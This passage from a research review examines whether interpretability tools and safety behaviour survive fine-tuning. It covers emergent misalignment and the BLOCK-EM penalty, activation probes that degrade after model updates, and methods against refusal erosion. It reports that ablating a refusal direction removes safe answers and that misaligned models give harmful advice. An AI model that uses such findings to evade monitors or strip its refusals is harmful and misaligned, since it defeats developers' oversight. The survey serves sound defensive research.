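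That may still be generous, because early replacements could have a larger effect even if all the layers contributed equally. Every generated token attends to the prompt at every layer. A replacement at layer 5 changes what the token attends to from layer 6 onwards, but a replacement at layer 25 changes this only in the last seven layers.

The other patching experiment is stronger. Each time the model generated a token, they replaced that token's activation at layer 20 with the one the base model computes for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and the model refused only 2% of the prompts. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights alone can't produce the behaviour, and the misaligned signal must already be present at layer 20. This is evidence against downstream bypass. But replacing the whole activation removes the signal regardless of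 which latents carry it, so the experiment can't distinguish dictionary drift from incomplete coverage.

The evidence against drift is weaker. The autoencoder reconstructed layer 20's activations well throughout the long training, as measured by the size of the error and the angle between the real and rebuilt vectors. This shows that the autoencoder could still describe the activations, but not that each latent still had the same function. A more direct test would steer the original 20 latents in the model where misalignment had returned and check whether they still controlled it.

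To test for incomplete coverage, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search for latents, comparing this model with the base model, and found 20 promising ones at layer 20. Their average steering score was 14 points, against 24 for the original 20 latents. So the model still contained directions that could control misalignment, though less strongly. Part of the gap may come from differences in how much misalignment the models show, since steering can't remove more than is there. The 24 also came from the original selection, so it doesn't measure the effect of those latents in the later model.

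They then combined the latents from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the long training with a penalty on all of them. Misalignment was lower than with 20 latents at every stage and penalty strength, but the larger set only partly restored the protection. Their ablations had shown that larger sets reduce misalignment more, with little difference between sources at the same size. The improvement fits incomplete coverage, but it doesn't show that the model had rerouted through the newly found latents. A comparison with 100 latents from the original search would test that.

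Incomplete coverage has the most support of the three, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude. But they computed the penalty on financial advice and tested for misalignment on other subjects, so the original latents could also have stayed at their base level on the training text and risen on the test prompts, like h in the example with x₂. The penalty would still have been near zero. Measuring those latents on the test prompts would show whether this happened.

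### Whether old dictionaries still describe a new model

The case against drift also rests on earlier findings that sparse autoencoders trained on one version of a model work on the next. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's middle-layer activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the base model, then measured how well the chat model still predicted text. On Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, the base autoencoder did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It failed on Gemma v1 2B, and on the rare activations with unusually large norms, such as those at the token that marks the start of a text.

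*Feature Drift* (2026) explains how an autoencoder can transfer well even when the model has changed how it uses the features. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on six base models from three families, at three depths each, and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction got only 7% to 8% worse, and most of that decline came from switching to chat text, not from switching models.

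They then looked at tokens whose activations differed clearly between the two versions (cosine below 0.9), which made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. They used the same dictionary to describe both versions' activations, but the active latents had an overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5 (shared latents divided by all active latents). The overlap is probably higher on ordinary text, since they selected tokens whose activations differed.

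They also compared latents that respond more to harmful instructions than to harmless ones in Gemma-2-2B. Only five of the top 64 in the base model were also in the chat model's top 64. Combining the chat model's 64 gave a direction that controlled refusal. When they removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's 64 lowered the share only to about 70%. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, because they read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a plain line break.

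Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and seldom creates new ones. If the same holds for BLOCK-EM, its penalty could have failed even though reconstruction was good, because the dictionary would still be accurate but the list of 20 latents would be out of date.

### Whether old probes still work

Researchers have tested the same question with linear probes, which are simpler than autoencoders. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies an activation by a learned weight vector and adds a constant to get a score, such as how likely a request is to be harmful. Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

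Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged, in 2,520 combinations of model, detection task, update, layer and training sample.

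Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% of the probes lost that much, and 54% did when the LoRA training ran on an already quantized model. In about 14% of the fine-tuned cases, the AUC fell below 0.70, the minimum Duan had set in advance for a usable probe. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information probes had a large drop in AUC, as did 8% of the refusal probes.

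In most cases the information was still there, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running both models on the same prompts and fitting a matrix that maps the updated activations back to the old ones. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Pairing activations from different prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the models. In the earlier example, a probe with weights (2, 0) scores the rotated activation (0, 1) as zero, and the matrix maps that activation back to (1, 0).

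*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that probes kept working after a larger change. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share the same alarming words. He then applied the probes to two successors of each model, a chat version and one trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1.

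The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. If rotation were the only cause of loss and the two groups formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30°. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98%. This may be partly because a probe responds only to movement along its weight vector, so some of the rotation could lie in directions it ignores. On the same models, directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

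The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The refusal probes in Duan's study also used XSTest, and they were the most stable of his four kinds. He included layers unsuitable for probing, while Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best. Probes for broad distinctions, read at a good layer, may survive fine-tuning more often than probes for narrow ones.

A probe's false positive rate can change even when its AUC is stable. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

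Neither result shows whether a computation survived, because a probe is not part of the model. The model's later layers train together with its activations, so they can adapt to a rotation that breaks a probe. A probe can also keep working after the model has stopped using the information the probe detects. In the example where w changed, a probe on a would work perfectly even though the output had changed sign. Tsatsos ran no causal test, and Duan describes his study as behavioural, so both measured what can be recovered from a model rather than how the model uses it.

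### Checks that a computation survived

Four checks together can show whether a computation survived.

1. Test the behaviour on new inputs. These should come from neither the fine-tuning data nor the text used for the anchor. Some should contain cues from the fine-tuning data, since misalignment can return only when such cues appear.
2. Patch the circuit's activations between the two models in both directions, to see whether they still share an encoding.
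3. Search for the circuit again in the fine-tuned model, with the same method and prompts, and repeat the search on the unchanged base model as a reference.
4. Ablate the old circuit in the fine-tuned model. Compare the harm with that of the same ablation in the base model and of ablating an equally large random set.

The toy examples show why one check isn't enough. The table also includes a rerouted model with output 2a + 2b, in which fine-tuning changes a from 1 to 0 and b from 0 to 1. "Ablated" means set to zero.

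| Model | Output | Base value of a copied in | a ablated | A new search finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2 | 0 | a |
| Reading weight w changed | −1 | −1 | −3 | a and b |
| Activation and weights rotated | 2 | 0 | 0 | a |
| Rerouted | 2 | 4 | 2 | b |

Testing only the output would pass both the rotated and rerouted models, although only the rotated model still depends on the old component. Patching alone would fail the rotated model even though its computation is intact. When the reading weight *w* changes, ablating *a* still lowers the output by 2, as in the base model. The old component still has its original effect, but another part of the network now overrides it. To repair that model, a developer would have to change *w*, not the component.

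These results are harder to interpret in real networks. Backup heads can mask the effect of an ablation, so the comparison has to be with the same ablation in the base model, where the backups also operate. A patch may fail only because the encoding rotated. Fitting a map between the two models' activations first, as Duan did for probes, could show whether the encoding was rotated or lost.

A new search that relies on the base model's dictionary can miss features that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder avoids this because its latents cover both models, with a separate direction for each latent in each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes crosscoders as a way to follow how concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning.

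In the entity-tracking study, the original 72 heads could still do most of the task in models fine-tuned on arithmetic, although a new search also found about 100 others. Ablating only the original 72 could show whether such a model still depends on them. If its performance barely dropped, the model would have come to rely on the newly found heads, even though the old circuit still worked.

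## Keeping safety behaviour through fine-tuning

Refusal is one of the behaviours developers most want to keep, but fine-tuning often weakens it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that even harmless training data could make a chat model refuse fewer harmful requests. Researchers usually measure this effect by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

Safety erosion removes a behaviour that training installed, while emergent misalignment adds a new one. A model with weakened refusal helps a user who asks for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model may give harmful advice in response to an ordinary question. A defence against emergent misalignment, such as BLOCK-EM, may therefore do nothing to protect refusal.

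### Whether safety erosion is ordinary forgetting

A network stores refusal in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so the simplest explanation of safety erosion is ordinary catastrophic forgetting, caused by gradient interference between the new task and refusal. If so, methods that protect other abilities should also protect refusal.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, looked for this interference directly. They considered a company that fine-tunes its chat model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. At each training step they computed one gradient on the customer's data and another on a small set of harmful requests paired with safe answers. When the cosine between the two gradients is negative, a step that improves the customer's task makes the model less safe. The cosine was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful, and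 −0.16 when all of them were.

The conflict grew with the share of harmful data, as the forgetting explanation predicts. But that explanation doesn't easily account for why harmless data also erode safety, since their cosine of 0.02 means almost no conflict.

The choice of task may explain part of this. The default task in SafeGrad's experiments is judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, so the 0.02 probably describes that task. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients from harmless mathematics and code mostly oppose the safety gradient. These tasks also erode safety most. In *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), a model fine-tuned on harmless data had an attack success rate of 66.0% after mathematics, 46.4% after code and 6.2% after film reviews.

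A gradient also measures only the effect of a tiny step. At a minimum of the safety loss the gradient is zero, so it can't conflict with any update, but a larger step in a direction where the loss rises steeply still does harm. Forgetting can therefore occur even when the cosine is near zero. A better test would measure how much of the new update lies along the directions in which the safety loss rises fastest, as Peng and colleagues did for image classes.

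### Whether the same remedies work

Alssum and colleagues tested whether methods designed against forgetting protect refusal. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of the three harmless tasks, using a different protective method each time:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalised changes to weights that mattered for the safety training.
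- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) anchored the model's last hidden layer on the new task's data.
- A-GEM stored some safety examples and used their gradient to remove the conflicting part of each update.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stored safety examples along with the aligned model's logits, and penalised any change in those logits.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The last column is the share of mathematics problems the model solved after training on them.

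| Method | Film reviews | Mathematics | Code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 66.0 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 1.6 | 44.8 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| LwF | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| DER | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.0 |

All four methods reduced erosion on every task, though EWC helped little on mathematics and cut the score on code from 20.7% to 8.5%. DER's success is weak evidence that erosion is forgetting, because rehearsing refusals would probably restore them whatever had weakened them. A-GEM's result is more informative because the method never trains the model on the safety examples. It only removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on those examples. A-GEM nearly eliminated erosion, which suggests that gradient conflict caused most of it, even when the fine-tuning data was harmless.

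However, the researchers had themselves added the refusals in a single round of supervised training, so the safety training was literally an earlier task. Commercial chat models go through longer and more varied safety training, so their refusals might erode differently.

### When the data are harmful

SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of an update with the same formula as A-GEM. When the dot product of the two gradients is negative, it replaces the user's gradient with

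g′(user) = g(user) − [g(user) · g(safe) / ‖g(safe)‖²] × g(safe)

If g(user) is (3, −1) and g(safe) is (0, 2), the dot product is −2. The formula subtracts −0.5 × (0, 2), which leaves (3, 0), so the update no longer opposes the safety gradient. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, computed from the KL divergence between the original model's answers to harmful requests and those of the model in training.

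Yi and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with 5% to 25% harmful examples in the customer's data. Without a defence, the model gave unsafe answers to an average of 49.4% of harmful prompts. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.0%, while accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%. It also remained more effective than rival methods as the share of harmful data grew. At 25%, mixing safety examples into the data left 37.5% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.2% for SafeGrad. However, SafeGrad used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

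The projection may explain only part of SafeGrad's effect. In the experiments on Llama 2, the attack success rate with A-GEM rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% when 10% of the data were harmful, while with DER it stayed between 1.7% and 5.9%. SafeGrad's extra safety loss resembles DER's penalty, and the published ablations vary that loss and its weight but always keep the projection, so they don't isolate the projection's effect. The choice of safety loss matters a great deal, at least when safety examples are few. With ten safety examples, the KL version left 4.6% of answers unsafe, while a version that trained on the safe answers directly left 31.5%.

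The results for LwF show that an anchor can fail when it uses only the new task's data. Its attack success rate on mathematics rose from 2.7% to 55.6% when the share of harmful data increased from 10% to 20%. DER, which computes its penalty on safety prompts, reached only 3.5%. But DER also made the model overcautious. After the run with 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for the undefended model. The LwF figures need checking because the paper gives identical attack success rates for clean data and 10% harmful data on each of the three tasks.

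### A toy model of eroding refusal

An informal experiment from 2026 shows how interference could erode a refusal inside a network. The experimenter taught a small transformer an ordinary ability and a refusal, then trained it on an unrelated task in three nearly identical runs. The gap between the logits for refusing and complying shrank smoothly, halving every 40 to 150 steps, but the refusal itself disappeared abruptly, after 210, 2,000 and 300 steps.

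A monitor that tracked internal signals gave a warning at step 60 in every run, before the refusal failed, but the ordinary ability had already degraded by step 20. In a control with a separate vocabulary, the refusal survived in two of three runs, though its logit gap shrank by about a third.

This illustrates the forgetting explanation but doesn't prove it. It is one toy network with a refusal simple enough to install by hand, and the refusal outlasted the ordinary ability, whereas refusals in real chat models seem unusually fragile. More usefully, it suggests that a behavioural test can miss erosion until the refusal is nearly gone, which is easy to check in larger models.

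### Why refusal may be easier to lose

The main argument against treating safety erosion as ordinary forgetting is that models learn refusal differently from other abilities. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 explanation by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, which later fine-tuning can easily alter. Knowledge of chemistry, by contrast, affects tokens throughout many different answers.

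A small change in a logit can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a model starts its answer by refusing with probability 0.95 and by complying otherwise. The logit gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If fine-tuning reduces the gap by 3, the probability of refusing falls to about 0.49. Since the first words usually determine the rest of the answer, the model now complies about half the time, though most of its computation may be unchanged.

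Shallowness explains why refusal is fragile but not what shifts the logits. Interference could still cause that shift, so the two explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. If refusal fails because it is shallow, the developer should extend safety training to later tokens before any fine-tuning. If interference is the only cause, protecting the old gradients during fine-tuning should be enough.

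*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) objects more broadly that preserving alignment is a separate problem, because research on forgetting has concentrated on performance at learned tasks. This is a fair description of the research, but the results on Llama 2 suggest that at least some of its methods also help preserve alignment.

### Safety loss from learning to reason

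The kind of computation the new task requires also seems to matter. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics and measured how often harmful requests drew harmful answers. They call an increase in this rate reasoning-induced misalignment, but it counts as safety erosion here because the models became more willing to follow harmful requests.

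The share rose by about one percentage point on average after training on simple calculations and by about five after training on word problems that need several steps. To check whether the problem text caused the rise, Yan and colleagues trained models on the same problems with answers that only copied information from the question. The share fell by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 points when the answers included the reasoning.

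The style of reasoning affected safety more than its length did. The researchers had a language model rewrite the worked solutions in two versions, one that took shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and one with the shortcuts removed. Training on the version with shortcuts increased harmful answers in all eight models, by an average of 14.8 points. Training on the version without them increased harmful answers by an average of 1.8 points and reduced them in five models. Developers might therefore limit the loss of safety by removing shortcuts from the training data, though Mixtral-8x7B became much less safe even without them.

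Yan and colleagues then looked for the cause in individual neurons. They report that neurons critical to safety changed more during mathematical training than a control group did. The extent to which these neurons became less useful for safety and more useful for mathematics also correlated with forgetting. They propose that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons, and present this as an alternative to catastrophic forgetting. But interference normally arises from shared neurons, so their evidence is more consistent with catastrophic forgetting than they suggest. The correlation also doesn't establish that the changes in those neurons caused the loss.

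### Early searches for safety neurons

If a small part of the network produced refusal and did nothing else, a developer could easily protect it. Two studies from 2024 seemed to find such a part.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families before and after safety training. They ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions, then tested the top ones with a form of cross-model activation patching. For each token the model without safety training generated, they replaced those neurons' activations with the safety-trained model's activations on the same text so far.

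According to the paper, copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, restored more than 90% of the safe version's performance. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. The paper's scores on four sets of harmful prompts varied, with the copied activations restoring 81% to 100% of the gain from safety training on BeaverTails but only 71% to 82% on HarmBench.

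The result shows that these activations are enough to make an unsafe model mostly safe. It doesn't show that safety training in general works through MLP neurons, because the training method could only rescale MLP outputs. Many of the neurons also mattered for helpfulness, and setting them to the values that suited helpful answers made the models less safe.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied weights instead of activations in the chat versions of Llama 2. They found that about 3% of the parameters mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Ablating these weights badly damaged safety but only mildly reduced general ability.

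They then tried the obvious defence of freezing the weights that scored highest for safety and fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions. The table shows attack success rates after training on different numbers of examples.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

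Freezing helped substantially only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples with more than half of its weights frozen. Even then, it answered nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning built new routes around the frozen weights (rerouting). The frozen weights may also have received different inputs, because the rest of the network could change. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it had no control that froze the same share of randomly chosen weights.

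### Refusal in the feed-forward layers

Later studies shifted from counting neurons to finding which parts of the network carry refusal and whether other abilities share them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested each hybrid on three sets of 30 harmful requests. They chose requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so a hybrid that refused all 30 would show a complete transfer of refusal.

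Copying all the MLP weights produced far more refusals than copying all the attention weights. In the first pair, the hybrids with the safe model's MLP weights refused 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 requests, while the hybrids with its attention weights refused 5, 2 and 10. In the second pair, the MLP hybrids refused 21, 4 and 17, and the attention hybrids refused 5, 0 and 0.

Zong and colleagues then copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, adding at each step the block that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In five of them, adding another block reduced refusal at some point. The blocks evidently depend on one another, so a developer who protects them one at a time could end up with a combination that works badly.

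Copying all the MLP weights in the first pair also made the model too cautious, so that it refused 11 of 30 harmless requests. These tests are small and cover two pairs of models, though the researchers report that the patterns held on larger sets of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

The finding matters for circuit preservation because researchers often describe circuits as lists of attention heads, and such a list would miss most of what these transplants transferred. The finding may also be good news, since MLP parts changed less than attention parts when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, though that study didn't track refusal. Attention still has a role, as Yan and colleagues found heads in Qwen3-4B that support refusal, and ablating them weakened the refusal signal more than ablating random heads did.

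### Safety directions that other abilities share

Another possibility is that safety training changes the weights along particular directions, which a developer could then protect or use as a filter. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it, and computed the main directions of the difference.

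They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along the safety directions, using the same kind of projection as low-rank circuit projection. If those directions were specific to safety, this should have made the models less harmful without reducing what they had learned about mathematics.

Removing directions from the updates reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing the safety directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, but harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the safety directions strongly affect everything a model learns, and that methods which filter updates in this way will make models less useful as they make them safer.

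This can be true even though *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that safety gradients occupy a compact subspace. A small set of directions can account for most of the safety gradient and still be important for other tasks, just as keystone neurons are few but needed for every task. Also, that paper examined gradients during fine-tuning, while the other study examined the total change made by earlier safety training.

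Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping representations. Yet linear probes can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, with over 95% accuracy on more than half of the attention heads Wei and colleagues tested. These results are compatible too. Suppose the activations for two kinds of prompt share 49 of their 50 main directions. Their overlap is 98%, but a probe can still tell them apart using the remaining direction. Neither measurement shows whether the model uses that direction to refuse, which is what matters for preservation.

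### Training only the safety neurons

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, turned the search for safety neurons into a way of repairing models. Wei and colleagues froze the safety weights and trained everything else, but NeST does the reverse:

1. Run a safety-trained model on harmful and harmless prompts, and record each MLP neuron's strongest activation on each prompt.
2. Train a linear probe in every layer to recognise harmful prompts, and keep the neurons with unusually high positive weights.
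3. Group neurons that respond to similar prompts.
4. Train one shared update for each group on refusals and helpful answers, with the rest of the network frozen.

On text models, the method trained about 400,000 parameters and reduced the average success rate of attempts to bypass refusal from 44.5% to 1.1%. On ten models that others had derived by further fine-tuning, the researchers reused the neurons and groups from the original models without a new search, and the average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%.

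The old map still worked, which suggests that fine-tuning had left the neurons connected to something that could produce refusal. But this doesn't show that the original mechanism survived, because the repair included new safety training.

NeST's success is compatible with the earlier failure of freezing. Training a few neurons may be enough to restore refusal, even though freezing a few can't protect it from changes in the many other places that can switch it off. A developer who can retest and repair a model after each round of fine-tuning may not need the original circuit to survive.

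### Anchoring the refusal direction

The method closest to preserving a refusal circuit is to hold steady the direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Researchers commonly estimate it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that this direction drifts during fine-tuning on instructions, and identifies the drift as a main cause of lost safety. Its remedy constrains how activations project onto the direction. One simple way to write such a constraint is

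loss = L(new) + λ × (h · r − h₀ · r)²

where r is the refusal direction, h the current activation, and h₀ the original model's activation on the same text. Suppose r is (1, 0) and h₀ is (3, 4). If fine-tuning changes the activation to (3, 9), the penalty is zero, because the part along r is still 3. If it changes the activation to (1, 4), the penalty is 4λ. The constraint therefore leaves the model free to learn along every other direction.

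The paper reports less drift and less safety erosion across several datasets and models, while keeping the gains on the new task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach but keeps several safety-related components of the activations stable, because later research found that a cone of directions can control refusal. It also warns that intervening on one direction can affect how another works, even when the two are perpendicular. Constraining a single direction may therefore let other parts of the refusal mechanism change.

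*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) also notes that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. For a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data, its method adds the original model's direction at the layer where refusal now appears. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Another attack measure fell from 18.4% to 10.8%, and a third rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. The original direction therefore still worked at the new layer, but anchoring only the old layer might have protected the wrong part of the model.

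These methods come closer than BLOCK-EM to preserving a wanted behaviour, but they share two of its limits. Fine-tuning can still change the components that produce the anchored signal and the later layers that act on it, and the methods need training prompts that make the signal vary.

### Separating refusal before fine-tuning

The order in which a model learns refusal and other abilities may affect how hard they are to separate. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a short string and copying the last. The model had to infer from examples in the prompt which task applied. Both tasks were equally common throughout training in the balanced version, while in the imbalanced version one task's share of the examples fell gradually from 90% to half.

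All 100 models trained with the imbalanced order learned both tasks, compared with 22 of 100 trained with the balanced order. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The models from the imbalanced order learned to refuse the right task and rarely refused the other, while those from the balanced order refused the other task much more often, especially early in fine-tuning.

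Bruijns and colleagues ablated the second attention layer by replacing its output with the average output. In the balanced models, accuracy on the two tasks fell to 52% and 43%. In the imbalanced models, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last. Activation patching also showed one shared pathway in the balanced models and two partly separate circuits in the imbalanced ones. It showed too that fine-tuning built refusal on the components that already did the copying, so refusal spread to the second task when the two tasks shared a circuit.

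The experiment measured how far refusal spread, whereas safety erosion is a decline in refusal, but both depend on whether training can change one behaviour without changing another. If large models behave in the same way, a developer who controls pretraining could make refusal easier to protect later, because freezing its circuit would block fewer of the changes needed for a new task. Most companies that fine-tune models start from a finished one, so they have to work with whatever separation between behaviours its pretraining left.
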